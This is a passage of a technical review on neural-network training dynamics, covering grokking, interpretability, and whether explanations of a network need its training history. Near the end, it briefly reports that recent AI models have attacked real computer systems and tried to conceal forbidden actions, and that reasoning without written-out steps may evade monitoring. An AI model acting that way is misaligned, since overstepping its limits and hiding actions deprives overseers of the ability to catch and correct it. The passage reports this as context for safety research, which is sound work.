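The most precise evidence for weight decay concerns timing. Many changes to a network's weights have no effect on its predictions for the training data but do affect its predictions for new data. After the network has fitted its data, the training loss exerts no force in these directions, so only weight decay acts on them. If $q$ is the amount of leftover weight in such a direction, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds this up. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the number of steps needed to shrink the leftover from $q_0$ to a small value $\varepsilon$:

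$$t \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{q_0}{\varepsilon}$$

with $\beta$ the share of each step that carries over. Halving weight decay doubles the delay, and as weight decay approaches zero the delay becomes infinite. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove a related result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model fits its data quickly, generalises badly for a period that can be made as long as one likes by reducing weight decay, and eventually generalises well.

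Kim's formula is exact only for models that are linear in their weights, but Kim also tested it on a small network trained to add modulo 17, using 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. In the runs that reached 90 per cent test accuracy, the time taken to reach it was almost exactly proportional to $(1-\beta)/\eta\lambda$. The measured slope on logarithmic axes was 1.01, compared with 1 for exact proportionality.

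All these runs shared one seed, which is a serious limitation. With five seeds and otherwise identical settings, Manir and Rupa saw delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and one network had not grokked after 400,000. The prediction matched the timing in the single-seed runs, but the mechanism behind it was only partly right. Kim identified the leftover directions at step 2,000, and the weight along them then shrank several times more slowly than the test loss improved. Kim attributes this to feature learning, which changes the directions themselves.

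*Grokking Can Be Steered* measured a similar quantity early in training. Stronger weight decay reduced it, as this account requires, but no single threshold separated the runs that later grokked from those that only memorised.

### A delay without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that groks for a different reason. Each input contains one core feature that always reveals the correct label but is very faint, with strength $\varepsilon$, and $d$ features that are pure noise. With $n$ training examples and $d$ only slightly smaller than $n$, the model can fit most of the labels by exploiting chance patterns in the noise. It does this quickly. Meanwhile its use of the core feature, $\theta$, grows from a small starting value towards 1. As in the two-layer linear network, $\theta$ is a product of two weights, so it grows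 slowly at first:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2\theta\left[\varepsilon\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)(1-\theta) - \lambda\right]$$

If $\lambda = 0$, nothing prevents $\theta$ from reaching 1, so the model groks without weight decay. Weight decay only subtracts from the growth. With 400 examples, 360 noise features, a core strength of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.001, the formulas give a delay of about 4,250 time units before test accuracy reaches 95 per cent. Weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the delay to about 5,170, and weight decay of 0.001 prevents the model from learning the core feature.

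More weight decay therefore shortens the delay before generalisation in Kim's model, where the network has to lose something that the training data cannot correct. It lengthens the delay in Gning and Dohmatob's model, where the network has to strengthen something useful that starts out too weak. Both models show early fitting followed by late generalisation, so the shape of an accuracy curve can't distinguish them, but the effect of changing weight decay might.

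A real network may have both problems. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the rotation circuit had to grow and the memorised solution had to shrink. Varma and colleagues regard grokking without weight decay as the main gap in their theory. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. If a network groks after 10,000 epochs with weight decay of 1, and the effect of gradient descent is equivalent to weight decay of 0.01, the same network would need about a million epochs without weight decay, so a researcher who stopped training at 40,000 would report that it never groks.

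On this view, weight decay often changes only how quickly grokking happens, and it looks necessary because training runs are short. This is still a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why too much weight decay prevents learning. A direct test would split a run into two branches at the start of circuit formation, remove weight decay from one, calculate the softmax in high precision in both, and train both far beyond the usual limit.

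Leon points out that some accounts may describe different levels of the same process. Jeong, Kim and Hwang's *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, examines what the network searches for during the delay. For tasks with the mathematical structure of a group, such as modular addition, they calculate before training which subspace the network will eventually use. A network confined to that subspace from the start generalised in 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training data. Networks without access to the subspace never exceeded an accuracy limit that the team had also calculated in advance. Moving a network towards the subspace during training made it generalise sooner.

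This is strong evidence that finding the subspace is the bottleneck on these tasks, much as finding the right attention pattern was in the parity experiments. The delay could still have several causes, since weight decay, the starting weights and the optimiser could all affect the speed of the search.

### Collapse after grokking

Most experiments stop soon after test accuracy rises, but Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training past that point in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer network without weight decay on a small set of handwritten digits. Its test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and fell to about 50 per cent by ten million, while training accuracy remained perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalise. Prakash and Martin call this loss anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happens without a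 change in the training data.

Adding weight decay made the collapse smaller in the digit network, so weight decay may help preserve generalisation even where generalisation can arise without it. The bracket network kept its accuracy without weight decay, but it is not a clear counterexample, because its task was different and a collapse can take much longer to appear than grokking.

The collapse coincided with what Prakash and Martin call correlation traps. To find them, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which should destroy any learned pattern, and look for directions that remain far stronger than expected by chance. Such a direction usually means a few weights have become extremely large. In the digit network, some traps corresponded to a memorised training image. The total weight norm and several other common measures did not reveal the collapse. Traps are therefore a useful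 warning sign, but removing them and continuing training would better test whether they cause the damage.

### Measures that have not settled

A network's internal structure may still be changing when it groks, even if its generalisation lasts. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) audited the practice of measuring a network at that moment and treating the result as a property of its final solution. The main measure was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the network's representations of numbers use.

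At the moment of grokking, the effective rank was three to five times its final value in networks without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in transformers. Measuring this early could also hide differences between networks. Two networks with slightly different limits on their weight norm had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 when test accuracy rose. After much longer training, the first was still at about 42, but the second had fallen to 12.

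Compression typically came at least 10,000 steps after generalisation, so it can't have caused the rise in test accuracy in those runs. The gap depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87 per cent of the compression was complete when the network grokked. Adding layer normalisation reduced this to 25 per cent.

Waiting longer is not always enough, because in some runs the rank levelled off and then fell again. Truong therefore recommends checking that the value taken as final has stopped changing. Other measures change at different times. Truong cites a measure of how well the Fourier circuit is synchronised, which reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. Researchers who date a structure's formation by one measurement may be dating only one aspect of it.

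### What carries over to language models

Grokking in the strict sense requires a training set small enough to memorise and train on repeatedly. Nanda and colleagues showed this by varying the amount of training data. When a transformer saw new five-digit sums at every step, its training and test losses fell together, with small sudden drops as it learned each digit of the answer. It grokked when trained on only 700 sums. They found the same pattern in a model trained to continue repeated sequences. When the sequences were always new, the model formed induction heads abruptly, but its test performance did not lag behind its training performance. It grokked when limited to 512 sequences.

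Language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times, which is closer to the fresh-data condition. Circuits therefore also form suddenly in language models, as induction heads do. A long delay between memorisation and generalisation is less likely for the training data as a whole, but remains possible for small bodies of text repeated many times. Xu and colleagues cite several reports of grokking in large language models, along with an argument that the conditions for it are rare in practice.

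Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect smoother curves. Modular addition has one fast, inefficient solution and one slow, efficient one, with nothing in between. Predicting text draws on many circuits that probably differ widely in speed and efficiency, so no single switch between circuits would dominate the curve. They suggest that efficiency may still matter for individual abilities. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, small transformers learned to use the context but later came to rely on memorised answers, unless they were trained with weight decay. Induction heads might be the more efficient circuit, but Varma and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

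Explanations based on weight norm have transferred less well. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that the pattern in *Omnigrok* does not transfer smoothly to realistic tasks, where researchers often need unusually large starting weights and weak weight decay to see it. Kim's formula assumes that every step uses all the data and a simple optimiser, but language models train on small batches, usually with Adam.

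Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. But Nanda and colleagues had to work out the finished algorithm by hand before they could track how it formed, and even then their measures could not predict when test accuracy would jump. Having to know the algorithm first is a practical obstacle to using progress measures on language models, because nobody has an equivalent description of most of what these models learn.

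Late collapse is also unconfirmed at that scale. Prakash and Martin report correlation traps in two open language models from OpenAI, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. But a trap in a finished model does not show that the model once generalised better, which could only be tested on earlier checkpoints.

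## Whether explaining a network requires its training history

Earlier checkpoints can help explain how a model works now, as well as reveal abilities it has lost. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers often need them for such explanations. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra criticised methods that look only at a network's final state and ignore how it developed. The title compares these methods to biology before the theory of evolution, when observers could mistake a bird raising a cuckoo's chick for a generous host.

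### Leftovers and by-products

Saphra's argument has three steps:

1. Training can leave structure in a network that the network does not need.
2. Researchers cannot always recognise such structure by examining the finished network, or even by intervening on it.
3. A claim that a structure serves some function therefore needs evidence about how the structure developed.

Some unneeded structure is left over from an earlier stage of training. Language models at first predict text much as counts of short word sequences would and pick up grammar later, so parts that served the early strategy may outlast it. Other structure forms as a by-product and never had a use of its own. Evolutionary biologists call this a spandrel, a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture in 1979. Where round arches support a dome, they leave tapering triangular spaces between them. Artists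 later filled these spaces in St Mark's in Venice with mosaics that fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists who treated every trait as an adaptation and, when one story about its purpose failed, invented another.

Attention sinks may be spandrels in this sense, a side effect of requiring attention weights to add up to one. But a by-product can acquire a use later, as the spandrels did when mosaics were added, so knowing how a structure originated isn't enough to determine what it does now.

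The second step of the argument depends on which tests researchers can run. The table shows what one would expect in idealised cases.

| Structure | Removed early in training | Removed at the end | Prevented from forming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working part | Damage | Damage | Damage, unless another part takes over |
| Leftover | Damage | No damage | Damage only if it was a stepping stone |
| Entangled leftover | Damage | Damage | Damage only if it was a stepping stone |
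| By-product | No damage | No damage | No damage |

At the end of training, a component left over from an earlier stage looks like a by-product, unless it has become entangled with the rest of the network, in which case it looks like a working part. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra suggests that other parts of the network may come to cancel the noise that outdated attention heads produce, so removing the heads leaves those parts correcting for noise that is no longer there.

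The prinia of the title is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists first assumed the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Ornithologists later found that the species such parasites prefer have more individual markings than other birds, and that host species gradually lost their intricate markings after spreading to islands without parasites. Saphra classes the first finding as correlational and the second as causal evidence about development, because the move to an island is a natural experiment.

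Researchers can collect the same kinds of evidence about networks by comparing models trained from different random seeds, following checkpoints and intervening during training. These methods can lead to different conclusions. For example, syntactic attention in BERT was unrelated to grammatical ability across finished models, but suppressing it during training harmed that ability.

### The case of selective neurons

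Saphra's main example comes from image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. A common index of selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Such neurons are easy to describe, and it is natural to suppose that a classifier recognises cats by means of its cat neurons.

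In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra explained the problem with this by noting that classifiers performed better when researchers intervened during training to stop highly selective neurons from forming. Biderman and colleagues attribute this finding to Leavitt and Morcos, and its explanation to Ranadive and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that selective neurons are a vestige of early training.

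Preventing the neurons from forming shows that a classifier can do without them, but an ordinary classifier might still use them. To test that, researchers removed the neurons from ordinary classifiers at different checkpoints and found that the classifiers needed them only early in training. Preventing them from forming presumably did no harm because a network that cannot form them learns by another route. If so, the neurons are left over from early training but were not necessary for later learning.

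The example supports the first step of Saphra's argument strongly and the other two more weakly. Researchers who trusted selective neurons mistakenly inferred importance from activity. Removing the neurons from the finished classifier would have corrected that mistake without earlier checkpoints. The earlier checkpoints were needed to explain why a network contains neurons it hardly uses.

### The objection from the final weights

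A defender of the methods Saphra criticises can point out that a network's weights completely determine its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as deterministic functions whose weights and architecture researchers know exactly. Researchers can calculate the output for any input and intervene anywhere in the network as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal computations explain its behaviour, and that a good explanation should match those computations step by step.

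Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained and the other's weights were drawn at random. They give the same output for every input and respond identically to every ablation and patch. Any correct account of how the first computes its outputs is therefore also correct for the second, which has no training history.

This argument also applies to entangled leftovers. Suppose a leftover head adds 5 to a logit on every prompt and a later layer subtracts 5. Removing the head alone does damage, but removing both changes nothing. Researchers could discover this cancellation in the finished network by testing the two parts together, but they may not know which parts to test. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and a cancellation can involve more than two parts. A checkpoint saved before the cancellation developed could show where to look, so using the training history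 may be the easiest way to find the cancellation even where it isn't logically necessary.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "function" that philosophers of biology distinguish. A heart's function can be what it contributes to the body now (the present-day sense) or the effect that explains why animals evolved hearts (the historical sense). The third step of Saphra's argument is sound for the historical sense, but it is only advice about evidence for the present-day sense. Saphra concedes in The Gradient that static analysis can establish simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information is accessible inside a model.

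Some researchers are more optimistic about interpreting finished networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a research essay from the company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons can be understood without first separating them into learned features. Researchers who first studied the image classifier InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

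That would make it much easier to describe how networks compute. But Cammarata's explanation of why the original layer was so confusing cites a cause in training, and relies on comparing networks trained with different architectures. A neuron that is easy to interpret may also be unnecessary to the network, as the cat neurons were.

### Why a structure exists and whether it will recur

The usual reply to the objection is that researchers want to know more than how one set of weights produces its outputs. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of a neuron that becomes active before a model produces French. When researchers increase the neuron's activity, the model produces more French. This helps explain how the model works but not why it works that way, and Saphra thinks people need to know why in order to predict its future behaviour.

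The reply is right when the question is why a structure exists. Identical weights can have different causes, and no test on the weights alone can reveal which cause produced them. Changing the training text might keep a structure out of the next model if it formed because the text was repetitive, but not if it formed because of the attention function.

Whether a structure will recur is partly a separate question, because researchers can train 20 networks from different seeds and examine only the finished ones. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes in which the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the individual components implementing them fluctuated. In another study, the attention heads most important for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers depending on the seed. Results like these show which level of description is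 likely to apply to another model. They require several training runs, but not necessarily a record of what happened during each one.

Even a large number of finished models can be misleading, though. Saphra's co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in its own region of low loss, but they could not tell from the finished models whether one cluster just contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the better one. The distinction mattered in practice, because longer training would help slow runs but not trapped ones. When the team examined several checkpoints, the models near the centre of each cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, although some other models did move to a better cluster.

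If all 20 networks were trained with the same data and optimiser, their similarity also doesn't show which of these was responsible for the shared structure, or whether that structure would still form if either changed.

### Similar structures with different origins

Guessing the cause from the finished structure is risky, because different processes can produce much the same result. Hebbian learning, often summarised as "cells that fire together wire together", is an example from neuroscience. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active, using only information available at that connection. Gradient descent also requires information about how each weight affects the error at the output. Neuroscientists have therefore often treated signs of Hebbian change in the brain as evidence against gradient descent.

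Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, show why this inference is unsafe. Take a layer with weights $W$ that turns incoming activity $h_a$ into outgoing activity $h_b = W h_a$. A Hebbian rule changes the weights in proportion to $h_b h_a^\top$. Suppose the layer actually follows some other learning rule $g$, together with weight decay of strength $\gamma$:

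$$\Delta W = g - \gamma W$$

Once the weights have stopped changing on average, the average of $g$ must equal $\gamma W$. Its overlap with the average Hebbian change is then

$$\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathbb{E}[g]^\top\, \mathbb{E}[h_b h_a^\top]\right) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\|h_b\|^2\right] > 0$$

If a weight stays at about 2 while weight decay removes 0.02 at every step, the learning rule has to add back 0.02 on average. A Hebbian rule would also increase the weight, so the two rules' average updates have the same sign, whatever objective the learning rule optimizes.

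Koplow and colleagues measured the agreement in trained networks, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. One of their rules took its signal from an untrained random network, so it could not learn the task.

| Weight decay | Gradient descent, small network | Gradient descent, transformer | Random rule, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
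| 0.00005 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All the networks were small. In larger ones, some layers moved in the opposite direction even under strong weight decay, which Koplow and colleagues cannot yet explain. Adding noise to the weights also tended to reverse the agreement. But the result also calls for caution in developmental studies, because the resemblance appears in the weight changes themselves. A researcher who watched only the last part of training could mistake any of these rules for a Hebbian one.

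The second example is localised receptive fields. Many neurons in the early visual system respond only to a small, continuous patch of the scene. Two well-known methods produce such fields by explicitly searching for efficient codes, in which few units are active at once or the units are statistically independent. This suggests, but does not prove, that neurons have localised fields because such fields are efficient.

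Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, obtain localised fields without rewarding efficiency. Their networks learn to tell apart two kinds of artificial input, one with correlations over short distances and one with correlations over longer distances. For a single ReLU neuron with weights $w$, they derive an approximate equation for early training:

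$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1)\,w$$

Here $\tau$ sets the speed, and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the short-range and long-range inputs. The first term determines the shape of the weights, and the second mainly limits their size. If each input value has a variance of 1, the expression inside $\varphi$ is the correlation between the input at each position and the neuron's total input.

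Whether a peak forms depends on how steeply $\varphi$ rises. At a correlation of 0.2, $\varphi$ is about 0.16 both for Gaussian inputs and for inputs that are always 1 or −1. At 0.8, it is 0.64 for Gaussian inputs but 0.82 for two-valued ones. Gaussian inputs strengthen every position in proportion, whereas two-valued inputs give extra weight to positions that are already strong, so a slight bump in the starting weights can sharpen into a localised field.

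The equation also predicts that localised fields should not form for a family of distributions called elliptical, even if extreme values are common. Researchers had treated common extreme values as a sign that localisation would occur. Lufkin and colleagues report that simulations with many neurons support the equation's predictions both of when localised fields form and of when they don't. They don't claim to have shown how real visual systems develop, and their inputs are idealised. But they have shown that efficiency is not the only possible explanation for localised fields, so more than one training process can explain the same structure.

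### What an explanation should aim at

If a structure's origin and its present operation are separate questions, researchers must still choose which to study more. Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that they should concentrate on how networks learn. A programmer can define and train an object recogniser in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through their architecture, objective and learning rule than through the properties of individual neurons. They suggested that the same might be true of brains.

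This explanation is short, but it leaves out what people usually want explained. The code for training a transformer was public before anyone had described an induction head. Nor can the ingredients explain differences between seeds, since all the runs share the same ingredients.

Simon and colleagues want to go further and derive the results of training from its ingredients, including the data. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They think the main obstacle is complexity, because researchers can observe all of training, down to every weight and gradient. They point to solvable cases such as deep linear networks, simplified limits such as infinite width, and simple empirical laws such as the one relating loss to model size. Their theory would make testable quantitative predictions, mostly about overall statistics such as the loss.

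A theory of this kind would not usually identify the attention head responsible for a particular answer. Simon and colleagues don't expect it to describe everything, which they compare to making a map as large as the territory. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and research on model mechanisms as its biology, with each supporting the other. The three subcircuits of the induction head show how this could work. The equations for multiplied quantities suggested why learning should be abrupt, and researchers identified those quantities from detailed knowledge of the circuit.

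Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), doubts that a general theory or a readable mechanism usually exists. He replaced neural networks with grids of cells in which each position follows one of two simple rules. A search changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept any change that did not make the result worse. In one test, the goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. Repeated searches found different solutions, most of which appeared to work without any recognisable plan. A simple solution with one well-placed rule also existed, but the search did not normally find it.

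Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to do what is required, much as someone might build a wall from stones lying around. The wall's pattern depends on the available stones, and no deeper theory explains it. Many of the computations are irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out their results much faster than by running them. Wolfram expects "pockets" of reducibility, where simple laws hold, but is unsure whether these will concern anything people care about.

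Wolfram's experiments show that successful learning doesn't guarantee a readable mechanism. They are weaker evidence that trained networks generally lack one, because random changes to a grid don't have the tendencies of gradient descent, such as learning strong patterns before weak ones. Much of his evidence is also that the computation looks complicated in pictures, which doesn't rule out a simple algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers by an algorithm that fits in a few equations, but they had to split its activity into frequencies to show this. The network may be one of Wolfram's pockets of reducibility, and nobody knows how common such pockets are in language models.

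Interpretability teams at two large companies now give less priority to explaining networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had spent the past year moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as well as descriptions of models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

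One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. Another is that recent models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. The team investigates why.

The change reflects a judgement about urgency. It doesn't show that complete accounts are impossible or that training history is unnecessary. A monitor that detects deception only has to work on the finished model, although its designers still have to check that it works on new cases. But finding the root cause of an unwanted behaviour, or anticipating how further training will affect a model, requires knowing how training produced the model's behaviour.

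### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose to judge progress by what researchers can do to training. They name three abilities, each more demanding than the last:

- Prediction means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before the run begins.
- Intervention means recognising that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it.
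- Design means choosing the properties first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

Researchers studying the Pythia models predicted that the models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The first experiments found no effect of training order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Partly trained checkpoints of a large model were also better predictors of what it would memorise than fully trained smaller models were. But without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise.

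Designing a model to have a chosen property is harder still. For example, a company might want an image generator to show women in each profession at the rates found in employment statistics. Matching those rates in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that would achieve this. Developers can instead correct the finished model's output, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2 by secretly adding words such as "female" to users' requests, but that leaves the learned bias in place.

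One advantage of the standard is that a persuasive story isn't enough to meet it. However, Biderman and colleagues warn that the three abilities are signs of understanding and don't amount to it. Someone could predict a property by extrapolating from past results without knowing what drives it, or find a training recipe by trial and error without knowing why it works. Kim's formula for the grokking delay is a milder case, since it was more accurate about the timing than about the mechanism.

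A theory, unlike a successful recipe, must also hold in cases where nobody has tried it. Biderman and colleagues call this requirement scope and borrow it from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, along with others such as simplicity and consistency with existing theories. As an example of a good prediction, they cite Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue must exist. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin based his prediction on an explanation of why the flower had that shape, which he could not have got by fitting a curve to data on known moths.

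The three abilities also test theories about training, and they can undervalue a good account of a finished network. Nanda and colleagues could explain how their network adds numbers, but they could not use their progress measures to predict when it would start to generalise. By Biderman and colleagues' standard, much of the work on that network remains, even though few accounts of how a trained network computes its answers are as complete.
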